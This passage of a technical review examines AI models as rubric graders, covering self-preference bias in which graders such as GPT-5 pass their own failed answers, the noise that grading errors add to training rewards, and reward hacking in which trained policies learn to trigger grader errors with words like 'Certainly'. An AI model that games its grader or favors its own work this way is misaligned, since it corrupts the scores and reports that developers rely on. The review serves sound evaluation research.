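The other two sets are less informative. The increase on the chatbot replies was below the 0.05 threshold Han and Kim had set in advance, and it wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. On HealthBench, the five rewritten criteria covered only 15% of the test cases, so even a useful rewrite might not have had a visible effect. Only one set, which uses graded levels, therefore shows a clear rise in consensus, and there's no evidence yet of the same effect on met/not-met criteria.

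Editing a criterion could make graders agree more without making them more accurate. In the ibuprofen example, one criterion requires the answer to tell the user to see a doctor the same day. Graders might disagree about whether "phone your doctor today" is enough. An editor could settle this by adding "a phone call counts" or "a phone call does not count". Either addition would make the graders agree, but only one matches what the physician meant, and the editor can't tell which from the graders' disagreement.

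The editor also belonged to the same model family as three of the five graders, so those three may have been especially likely to share its readings. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous criteria, then using a few human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide what those criteria should say.

### What agreement among graders can replace

If experts have already tested one grader, measuring another grader's agreement with it can replace some expert labeling. On the same set of met/not-met verdicts, two graders' accuracies can't differ by more than the share of verdicts on which they disagree. Gemini matched the physicians on 79.6% of the HealthBench pairs. A cheaper grader that agreed with Gemini on 98% of those pairs would therefore match the physicians on between 77.6% and 81.6%, and no physician would need to check it. But Jev agreed with Gemini on only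 81.5%, which only places Jev's accuracy between 61% and 98%. This method doesn't work if experts never tested the first grader, as when an untested panel of models serves as the reference in training.

Experts can also use disagreement between graders to decide which verdicts to check first. Jev and Gemini disagreed on 75 of the 406 HealthBench pairs. Physicians who reviewed only those 75 would find 33 Gemini errors, a rate of 44%, compared with 20% if they picked pairs at random. They would miss Gemini's other 50 errors, because Jev made them too. To find any of those, they would have to check a sample of the verdicts the graders agreed on, where about one in seven was wrong.

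## Graders marking their own answers: how the choice of grader moves scores and rankings

The grader for a benchmark often comes from the same company as one of the models under test, and sometimes it is one of those models. It may then give that model's answers higher scores than equally good answers from other models.

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favor its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested for it in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using 12 models from five families. Each model answered the questions and then graded all 12 sets of answers.

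### Measuring self-preference

A grader that passes many of its own failures may just be lenient with everyone. Pombal and colleagues therefore use a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failed criteria that the grader passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes}}$$

"Unrelated" excludes other models from the grader's family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a higher ratio means the grader grades its own failures more leniently.

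Qwen3-235B's answers failed 65 criteria on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. When it graded these answers itself, Qwen wrongly passed 52 of the 65 failures, or 80%. On average, it wrongly passed 61.7% of an unrelated model's failures. Qwen was therefore 30% more likely to pass a failure when the answer was its own ($0.80/0.617 = 1.30$).

It helps to look at the two rates as well as their ratio, because the ratio can look reassuring when a grader is bad. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B passed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of other models' failures. Its ratio was 1.03, and with the second rate that high, it could not have exceeded 1.04. When a grader rarely passes failures, a difference of a few percentage points can produce a large ratio.

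### Criteria that a program can check

With subjective criteria, it's hard to tell self-preference from a reasonable difference of opinion. A model might answer the way it judges best, then credit the answer for the same reason. Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem by using two benchmarks where a program determines the correct verdict. IFEval has instructions like "no commas", which a few lines of code can check. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each hidden test of the solution becomes a criterion. If a grader marks its own code as passing a test that the code fails, the grader is wrong.

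The table shows the ratios for the largest model in each family, plus the open model gpt-oss-120b. An asterisk means the 95% interval includes 1.

| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47* | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30* | 5.97 | 1.00* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98* | 1.78 | 0.93* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83* | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03* | 1.10 |
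| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12* | 1.34 | 0.71 |

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 graders were clearly more lenient with their own code, and the other four showed no detectable self-preference. The IFEval results are weaker because strong models fail few of these criteria, so although eleven ratios were above 1, most intervals were wide. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47, for example, comes from just seven wrong passes on 32 failures.

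A model's self-preference seems to vary by task. Llama 4 Maverick was too lenient with its own code but relatively harsh on its own health answers, and Qwen3-235B favored itself on instructions but not on code.

#### Why GPT-5's ratio is so high

When grading code on LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 marked 38% of its own failed tests as passed, but only 1.9% of an unrelated model's. Pombal and colleagues checked whether this could be because GPT-5 writes better code, which would make its remaining mistakes harder to spot. They compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 still marked its own failures as passed 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's.

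This check controls for how hard the tests are, but not for how subtle the mistakes are. Two programs can fail the same test, one because of an obvious bug and the other because of a subtle one. Results from a panel of graders suggest that GPT-5's bugs are subtler. The panel consisted of GPT-5 and the largest model from each of the other four families, and its majority vote on each criterion wrongly passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had one vote in five, so at least two other graders must have accepted the faulty code each time.

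A model can also misunderstand a problem, write the wrong program and then approve it because of the same misunderstanding. This raises the model's score even though it isn't favoritism in the ordinary sense.

#### How far panels help

The panel cut GPT-5's ratio from 20.15 to 4.18 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29, but some bias remained. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically significant. Pombal and colleagues also compared 2,497 possible panels and found that the members' accuracy mattered most. Panels drawn from more model families did no better on LiveCodeBench, which fits the earlier finding that graders share many errors.

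Asking for more reasoning didn't help either. Turning on reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. A grader can become more accurate overall while improving less on its own answers.

### How much HealthBench scores move

HealthBench has no correct verdicts for these answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the reference: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No physicians graded the answers, so the results show only how far a grader differs from this panel's majority vote.

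A grader's bias toward a model is the difference between the grader's score and the panel's score for that model, minus the grader's average difference across all models. Subtracting the average removes the grader's general strictness or leniency. By this measure, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5 by 4.6.

Adding these deviations to the panel's scores gives an idea of what the leaderboard would look like with each grader:

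| Model | Panel | Gemma 3 4B as grader | GPT-5 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 58.7 | 75.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.0 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.5 | 55.2 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.6 | 64.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.2 | 65.7 | 54.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.7 | 58.6 | 45.6 |

When Gemma 3 4B is the grader, a 23.5-point gap between it and GPT-5 almost disappears, and GPT-5 falls behind two larger Gemma models. Nobody would choose such a small model to grade a serious benchmark, but the result shows how much a poor grader can distort scores and rankings.

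GPT-5 ranks first with either the panel or GPT-5 as the grader, but its lead over gpt-oss-120b grows from 8 points with the panel to 14 with GPT-5. The order at the top doesn't change because the other models in this study were too far behind. If the leading models were two or three points apart, a 4.6-point bonus could determine which one ranks first.

Some of that bonus may be deserved. The two Claude graders, which are not from GPT-5's model family, also scored it higher than the panel, by 1.0 and 1.9 points. If their scores are accurate, the panel slightly underrates GPT-5, and the undeserved part of the bonus is closer to 3 or 4 points.

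The reference can also hide self-preference, because a grader on the panel helps determine what counts as correct. When Pombal and colleagues left each grader's family out of the panel, gpt-oss-120b's ratio rose from 1.00, which had made it look unbiased, to 1.26, and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67. The Llama and Claude graders' ratios stayed below 1, which makes their lack of self-preference on HealthBench more believable.

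### Which criteria are most affected

Pombal and colleagues examined which kinds of HealthBench criteria make self-preference stronger. They modeled the odds that a grader gives a more generous verdict than the panel, which on a negative criterion means overlooking a fault.

| Type of criterion | Extra odds of a generous mistake on the grader's own answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | × 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
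| Emergency referrals | × 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Global health | × 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Complex responses | × 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Negative criteria | × 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

Suppose a grader makes generous mistakes on 20% of criteria, or odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 2.2 raises the rate to 35%, while multiplying them by 1.08 raises it only to 21%. The paper's abstract describes negative criteria as particularly susceptible, but the effect is tiny. Emergency referrals are more worrying, since a mistake there could give credit to an answer that didn't send someone to hospital.

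The estimate for communication is very uncertain, though the true value is probably above zero. All of the intervals may also be somewhat too narrow, because the model-fitting method tends to understate uncertainty.

HealthBench also labels each criterion by the quality it tests, such as accuracy, completeness or communication quality. These labels made no detectable difference to grader bias, and graders were no more biased on communication quality than on accuracy. The bias may depend on the kind of conversation rather than on how subjective the criterion is.

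### Newer graders on medical questions

The models in that study are now more than a year old. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones on 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model graded all eight answers, including its own, without seeing the models' names. It scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria, then ranked them by overall clinical judgment. Each grader was compared with the average of the other seven.

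All eight graders ranked their own answers higher than the other graders did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol ranked its own answers between first and second on average, while the other graders ranked them between fourth and fifth. Claude Opus 5's gap of 0.97 places is close to the maximum possible, because the other graders ranked its answers about second.

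The scores are less consistent. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. Terra is probably strict with every answer but slightly less strict with its own. A simple comparison of scores doesn't separate these two effects.

Removing the five criteria made little difference, with an average effect of 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design doesn't control self-preference effectively. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this test, because the graders didn't have to base their rankings on their scores. Ranking eight answers side by side is also closer to pairwise comparison than to rubric grading, and Pombal and colleagues found pairwise comparison much more prone to self-preference. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't known whether Sol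 or its critics ranked Sol's answers more accurately.

### A case with no self-preference

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found no sign that models favored their own answers. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. Most of the rubrics included the official answer.

| Grader | Luna's answers | Sonnet's answers | Sonnet's lead |
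|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87.4% | 88.6% | 1.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 86.4% | 0.3 points |

If the graders favored their own answers, Sonnet's lead would be larger when Sonnet was grading. It was slightly smaller.

The official answers may be the reason. On a subset of 12 questions, Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept any official answer, and the graders remained just as consistent. When Lin removed the official answers too, the graders agreed much less with one another and scores rose by 7.4 points. Lin didn't report whether self-preference appeared without the official answers, though that would have been the most useful test.

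This could also explain why graders favored themselves on LiveCodeBench, even though its criteria are completely objective. A grader there has to work out the answer itself, as with the invoice criterion that didn't state the totals, and may repeat the mistake it made when writing the code.

Still, Lin's study is small. It covers only two model families, the best answers scored close to full marks, and no human examiner graded them.

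### Three effects of changing the grader

Replacing a grader can change scores in three ways. Take three invented models, A, B and C, whose correct scores are 60, 57 and 50:

| Model | Correct score | Stricter grader | Grader that favors B | Noisy grader, first run | Noisy grader, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 52 | 60 | 61 | 58 |
| B | 57 | 49 | 62 | 56 | 59 |
| C | 50 | 42 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

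The stricter grader scores every model eight points lower, so the ranking and the gaps between models stay the same. The drop matters if someone compares these scores with another grader's, or if a model must reach a fixed score before release.

The second grader adds five points to B and nothing to the others, which puts B ahead of A. Self-preference, a preference for long answers and a bias against some model's style all shift scores in this way. Regrading the same answers won't remove the bias, because the grader will favor B again.

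The noisy grader has no consistent bias, but its verdicts vary from run to run. A and B have close enough scores that this variation can swap their ranks, while C stays last. Averaging over more runs or more criteria brings the scores closer to the correct ones.

#### How large is the random variation?

Hisada and colleagues had their grader judge the same answers against identical criteria twice, and 7.3% of the verdicts changed. If a share $f$ of $n$ equally weighted verdicts changes at random, in either direction, the score typically moves by

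$$\sqrt{f/n}$$

A single case in their benchmark has about 13 criteria, so random variation would typically move its score by 7.5 points. Over all 1,022 criteria, it would move a model's score by only about 0.8 points, much less than the 4.6 points that GPT-5 gave itself. Random variation is therefore a serious problem for judging one answer but a fairly small one for a whole benchmark.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) studied how the choice of grader affected rankings in September 2026. The tasks didn't use rubrics. On two benchmarks, the graders chose the better of two answers, and on the third they scored each answer from 1 to 10. Four graders judged the same answers from ten models, with ten runs each. Ayyagari set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Many people assume that this makes verdicts repeatable.

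Graders varied widely in how consistently they repeated their own verdicts. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts on 0.13% of comparisons on one benchmark, while two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed on 9.7% on another. For the main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was about 5%, and its verdict changed at least once on one comparison in eight.

These changes mostly averaged out. On the two benchmarks with paired comparisons, Gemini produced the same top one, top three and top five in all ten runs. The Sonnet graders were less stable, and one of them gave a different top three in more than half of the pairs of runs.

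Ayyagari also chose 15 orderings that one would expect to hold, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve of them held in every run of the main grader, but only eight held in every run of every grader. It would be easy to read the drop from 12 to 8 as random variation, but the reasons for failure show otherwise:

| Result | Orderings |
|---|---|
| Held in every run of every grader | 8 |
| Graders disagreed about the winner | 3 |
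| A grader changed its winner between runs | 2 |
| Every grader preferred the other model | 2 |

Random variation explains only two of the seven failures. In one, Gemini reversed the order of two Llama models in four of its ten runs, but the models were practically tied, with 39.6% and 39.3% of their comparisons won. In the other, Sonnet 4.5 reversed an ordering in one of ten runs. Of the four orderings that held under the main grader but not under all graders, three failed because the graders disagreed, which is the second effect in the invented example.

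One of those three may be a case of self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only grader to rank itself above Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude graders ranked Qwen higher. But a length limit cut off about 13% of the answers on that benchmark, and Ayyagari suggests the graders may have disagreed because they treated unfinished answers differently.

Even a perfectly repeatable grader would leave some rankings uncertain, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions. On the same benchmark, six of the nine pairs of neighboring models were too close to separate when Gemini graded them. The number would still have been six without any random variation in Gemini's grading, so more runs wouldn't help here, though more questions would.

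### When a second grader changes nothing

Changing the grader often doesn't change a study's conclusions. Hisada and colleagues regraded nine models with a second grader, which agreed with the first on 86.0% of verdicts, and found that adapting the rubric to Japan raised scores by almost exactly the same amount with either grader. Both versions of the rubric were applied to the same models, so a grader's bias toward one model largely cancels out in the comparison.

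In Lin's study, replacing the two most expensive graders with the two cheapest changed an answer's score by 1.9 points on average and 16.7 points at most. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 0.2%. The remaining 4.3% came from graders treating particular answers differently, which could still change the order of two models with similar scores.

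## From disagreement on a criterion to noise in a reward: a worked example

A wrong verdict changes a score on a benchmark, but in training it also changes what the model learns. The model being trained is called the policy, and the reward for each of its answers is that answer's case score. Reward noise is the difference between the reward a grader gives and the reward a correct grader would give.

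Suppose a grader returns "met" on a share $a$ of the criteria that an answer doesn't meet (false positives) and "not met" on a share $b$ of those it does meet (false negatives). Write $v=1$ if the answer really meets a criterion and $v=0$ if it doesn't. The expected verdict is then

$$a(1-v) + (1-b)v = a + (1-a-b)\,v$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for programs that check mathematical answers. On average, grading errors multiply the real differences between answers by $J = 1-a-b$, which statisticians call Youden's index. (The HealthBench section used the same factor for differences between models, written as the difference between two rates of "met".) $J$ is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a coin toss. A negative $J$ means that the grader returns "met" more often for answers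 that fail the criterion than for answers that meet it.

The formula assumes that every criterion has a correct verdict. A disagreement with an expert isn't always an error, so error rates estimated from expert labels are only approximate.

### Twelve criteria and a 15% error rate

Suppose a rubric has 12 equally weighted criteria and the grader's error rates are both 15%, so $J = 0.70$. Answer A meets eight of the criteria and answer B meets six. A's true lead is $2/12 = 0.167$, but its average lead in the grader's scores is $0.70 \times 0.167 = 0.117$.

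Each verdict also varies around its average, with a variance of $0.15 \times 0.85 = 0.1275$. If errors on different criteria are independent, the standard deviation of one case score is

$$\sqrt{0.1275/12} = 0.103$$

For the difference between two scores it is $0.103\sqrt{2} = 0.146$. Treating that difference as normally distributed, the grader ranks A higher with probability

$$\Phi(0.117/0.146) = \Phi(0.80) \approx 79\%$$

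where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A meets only one more criterion than B, the probability falls to about 65%.

The normal approximation hides the ties, which are common because scores move in steps of one-twelfth. The exact probabilities, still assuming independent errors, are:

| A's true lead | A scores higher | Tie | B scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two criteria | 70% | 16% | 13% |
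| One criterion | 55% | 21% | 24% |

The figures of 79% and 65% in effect count half of the ties as correct.

### One heavily weighted criterion

Now give one criterion 11 points and the other eleven 1 point each. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, calculate an effective number of criteria for unequal weights:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{22^2}{121+11} = 3.7$$

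The rubric has 12 criteria, but random errors average out only as well as they would over three or four equally weighted criteria. So the standard deviation of a case score rises from 0.103 to $\sqrt{0.1275/3.7} = 0.19$.

If both answers meet the heavy criterion and A meets two more of the light ones, the grader now ranks A higher 72% of the time, counting half of the ties. If the answers differ only on the heavy criterion, the grader ranks them correctly 85% of the time, and the ranking depends almost entirely on its two verdicts on that criterion. The normal approximation would give 60% for the first case and 91% for the second. It is poor here because one verdict moves the score by half of the available points.

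### A check against physicians' verdicts

An error rate of 15% is realistic. In the Japanese HealthBench study, the best grader's kappa of 0.70 implies that it disagreed with the physicians' adjudicated verdicts about 15% of the time. The study's cases average 13 criteria each. With equal weights and independent errors, the error in a case score would have a standard deviation of about 0.10 and an average absolute value of about 0.08 (0.8 standard deviations, as for a normal variable).

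Hisada and colleagues report an average absolute error of 0.144. Three other runs of the same grader gave 0.132 to 0.147, so 0.144 was typical. The errors are about as large as we would expect if each case had only four equally weighted criteria.

Shrinkage explains some of the excess. A case with a correct score of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.78 under our error rates. If correct scores typically vary by 0.25 between cases, shrinkage raises the predicted error to about 0.10.

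The weights probably explain more. Negative criteria are especially noisy because an error on one moves the score, but its points don't count toward the denominator. In an invented rubric with nine criteria worth 5 points and four worth −8, independent errors at a 15% rate would give an average error of 0.14, almost exactly the observed figure.

Errors within a case are probably correlated too. One rubric in the Japanese set concerns a breastfeeding patient who takes an antidepressant. It deducts ten points for suggesting a change to the dosing schedule without first consulting the psychiatrist, and another ten for suggesting split or skipped doses. A grader that misread one sentence could get both verdicts wrong and deduct 20 points.

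All nine graders were too strict, but general strictness matters less for this grader, whose case scores were only 0.046 too low on average. It matters a lot for others, such as GPT-6.1-Sol, whose case scores were 0.219 too low on average. That accounts for most of its average absolute error of 0.261.

Finally, Hisada and colleagues collected physicians' verdicts on only one answer per case. The best grader's case scores correlated at 0.78 with the physicians' scores, but some of that correlation could come from differences in difficulty between cases. The data can't show how well the grader would rank several answers to the same question, as the training method described below requires.

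### What averaging removes

Random errors mostly average out over a whole benchmark, but a consistent bias doesn't. In the equally weighted example, the random error falls from 0.103 for one case to $0.103/\sqrt{5000} = 0.0015$ for the average over HealthBench's 5,000 cases.

By contrast, suppose a stricter grader has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 25%, so that $J$ is still 0.70. A model that really meets half the criteria will score 0.40 on average, however many cases the benchmark has.

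### Comparing answers to one prompt

Many developers train on rubric scores with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out its steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, which gives each answer an advantage $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/\sigma_r$.
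4. An update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

If the grader replaced every correct score $s$ with exactly $a + Js$, where $J$ is positive, training wouldn't change, because subtracting the average removes $a$ and dividing by the standard deviation removes $J$. A grader that is equally strict with every answer in a group therefore does little harm here, even though it would lower a benchmark score.

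Errors that favor one answer don't cancel out. In the table below, A is the best of four answers, and the other three are equally good. The last two columns assume that D's confident style raises the false-positive rate on its six unmet criteria from 15% to 60%. The scores are averages, so they leave out random error.

| Answer | Correct score | Score with equal error rates | Advantage | Score if D's style misleads the grader | Advantage |
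|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.675 | 1.73 | 0.675 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.58 | 0.50 | −0.98 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.58 | 0.50 | −0.98 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.58 | 0.725 | 1.23 |

The update now reinforces D's style more strongly than A's better content. It also penalizes B and C more heavily, even though their scores haven't changed, because all four advantages are computed from the same average and standard deviation.

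In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) observed this effect by having one grader score the same groups of answers twice. A change in one score shifted the whole group's advantages, and the two sets of scores sometimes produced updates in opposing directions. Their method estimates how far repeated scoring would shift the advantages, then weakens or skips updates that might reverse. But it compares the grader only with itself, so it can't detect a mistake the grader makes both times.

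Random errors don't cancel within a group either. With 12 equal criteria and our error rates, if the answers' correct scores have a standard deviation of two criteria, about 56% of the variance in their rewards reflects real differences in quality. With a standard deviation of one criterion, that share falls to 24%. If the answers are equally good, the differences in reward are all noise, but dividing by the rewards' standard deviation still turns them into advantages of ordinary size.

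*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument about noisy rewards in general. In its experiments with a learned reward model, leaving out the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of the answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that this division makes updates noisiest on prompts where rewards vary little. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that noise can reverse the sign of an answer's advantage when the noise is about as large as the answer's real distance from the group average.

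#### Different error rates for different criteria

Some criteria are harder to grade than others. If criterion $i$ has its own factor $J_i$, the expected reward is a constant plus

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i J_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

for a rubric with only positive weights. So the policy trains on weights of $w_iJ_i$ rather than $w_i$. In the ibuprofen example, sending the user to a doctor was worth seven points and mentioning warning signs was worth three. If the factors were 0.3 and 0.9, the effective weights would be 2.1 and 2.7, and training would put the warning signs first. GRPO can't cancel this distortion because it changes how the answers compare with one another.

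*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tested whether a reward that combines verdicts using a statistical model from educational testing could help. It corrupted rubric verdicts at a rate of 20% and compared the resulting advantages with those from clean verdicts. When the errors fell on criteria with hedged wording or on the longest criteria, the new reward matched the clean advantages better than the ordinary score did, but by only 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points respectively.

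### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random grading errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on the question or on other features of the answer, as when a grader accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. Random errors partly cancel over many updates because they reward and punish the same behavior at different times. A systematic false positive rewards the same feature every time, so the policy can learn to produce it.

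Running a grader twice partly separates the two kinds. The best Japanese grader changed about 7% of its verdicts between runs. Roughly half of those changes, or about 3.7% of all verdicts, must have been from wrong to right. Since about 15% of verdicts were wrong, around three-quarters of the wrong ones would recur on a second run. Averaging several runs wouldn't remove these recurring errors, though they may not all come from a feature that a policy could copy.

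Egashira and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic with a perfect checker, then deliberately added errors to the checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to use the word but kept most of its correct reasoning, so accuracy plateaued at a lower level. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote Python-like code with invented results. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training.

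The outcome depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start and on whether answers with the trigger tended to be right, not simply on the initial error rate. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct number. Accepting near misses on only one side produced fewer false positives at first but worse results, probably because it pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

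Systematic false negatives did less damage. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Some errors recur on particular tasks without giving the policy a feature to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies these errors in programming, where incomplete tests repeatedly accept wrong code for the same problems. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such errors gradually reduce accuracy or have limited effects, while errors the policy can trigger may cause a plateau or a collapse.

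### Theory and corrections for right-or-wrong rewards

Most of the theory covers tasks where a checker gives the whole answer a reward of 1 or 0. Rad and colleagues proved, in a simplified model of GRPO, that the sign of $J$ determines whether the policy learns. The share of wrong answers falls toward zero when $J$ is positive, shows no systematic change when $J$ is zero, and rises toward one when $J$ is negative. As long as $J$ is positive, noise changes only the speed of learning, so training with $J=0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as training without noise. The proof assumes that the policy is sometimes right at the start and that the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Experiments on Python tasks reproduced the boundary at $J=0$.

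El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that noise leads to a strictly lower final accuracy, though still above the starting model's. This seems to contradict Rad and colleagues' result about the endpoint. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results by pointing to the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues' result applies without the penalty. With it, the policy stops where moving further would add more penalty than reward, and a weaker signal makes it stop closer to its starting point.

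In practice, training can also tolerate less noise than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

If the error rates are known, a developer can correct for them. Cai and colleagues' backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1-a-b}$$

which is right on average. At our error rates, a reward of 1 becomes 1.21 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.21. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies random error, so they also propose a forward correction, which adjusts the updates and needs only the false-negative rate. To estimate that rate, they send a sample of rejected answers to a second checker. Both corrections have to bypass GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel them.

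El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code with their own correction. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either team's method against false positives that a policy could exploit. They also report that the forward correction failed on wrong answer keys made from the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true noise rates.

### Why rubrics may behave differently

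The closest experiment to a rubric comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models on programming problems with three tests each and used the share of tests passed as the reward. In each noisy setting they flipped 10% of test results, but grouped the errors differently:

| What one error flips | Final score of Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 |
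| Every test for every answer in the group | 0.883 |
| One test for every answer in the group | 0.881 |
| Every test for one answer | 0.863 |
| One test for one answer | 0.852 |

All four kinds of noise give the same expected reward, $p + (1-2p)r$, where $p$ is the flip rate. Their effects differ because GRPO normalizes each group. Flipping the whole group exactly reverses its advantages, so the average update keeps its direction and loses 20% of its size. The independent errors in our 12-criterion example correspond to the last row, which had the lowest score. That row comes from only two training runs, and a reward with three tests averages out less noise than one with 12 criteria. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the results don't cover errors that a grader repeats whenever it sees the same problem.

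Even the theorem about $J$ doesn't transfer directly to rubrics. With a right-or-wrong reward and a positive $J$, answering correctly still maximizes expected reward. A rubric has a separate $J_i$ for each criterion, and their average can be positive while one of them is negative. If a grader usually misreads a double negative in a safety criterion, training could improve performance on the other criteria while teaching the policy to violate that one.

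Positive factors on every criterion are enough if an answer can meet all the criteria at once. When criteria conflict, for instance when one rewards more detail and another penalizes length, the effective weights $w_iJ_i$ determine which the policy favors, and further training moves it toward the wrong compromise.

A developer could apply the backward correction to each criterion before adding up the points. This would restore the intended weights on average, and GRPO wouldn't cancel it because the adjustment differs between criteria. But the developer would need two reliable error rates for each criterion or type of criterion, and the correction would add the most noise to the criteria that the grader judges least accurately. The error rates could also change as the policy learns to write answers that the grader is likely to accept.

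## Training against a weak and a strong grader: how errors were exploited

Correcting a reward for grading errors is easiest if the grader's error rate stays constant. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how the errors changed during training. "Reward hacking" means that a policy earns more reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure.

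The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four separate runs with identical settings. Two runs used medical questions and two used science questions, with one run in each subject using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and the other a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, the grader scored them against a rubric, and GRPO used the scores to update the model.

The questions and rubrics came from RubricHub. Li and colleagues had language models write its criteria, with no experts involved. Several models draft criteria from a question and a sample answer, a model merges the drafts, and a final step compares two of the best answers to find harder criteria to add. The medical questions average more than 30 criteria each, so random grading errors should average out fairly well, but errors that a policy can learn to trigger won't.

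### How the two graders compared before training

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the graders against a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The reference in the next table is the panel's majority verdict, not an expert's. The answers were the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 questions in each field.

| Candidate grader | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False positives, medicine | False positives, science | False negatives, medicine | False negatives, science |
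|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| **gpt-oss-120b (strong)** | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| **GPT-4o-mini (weak)** | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
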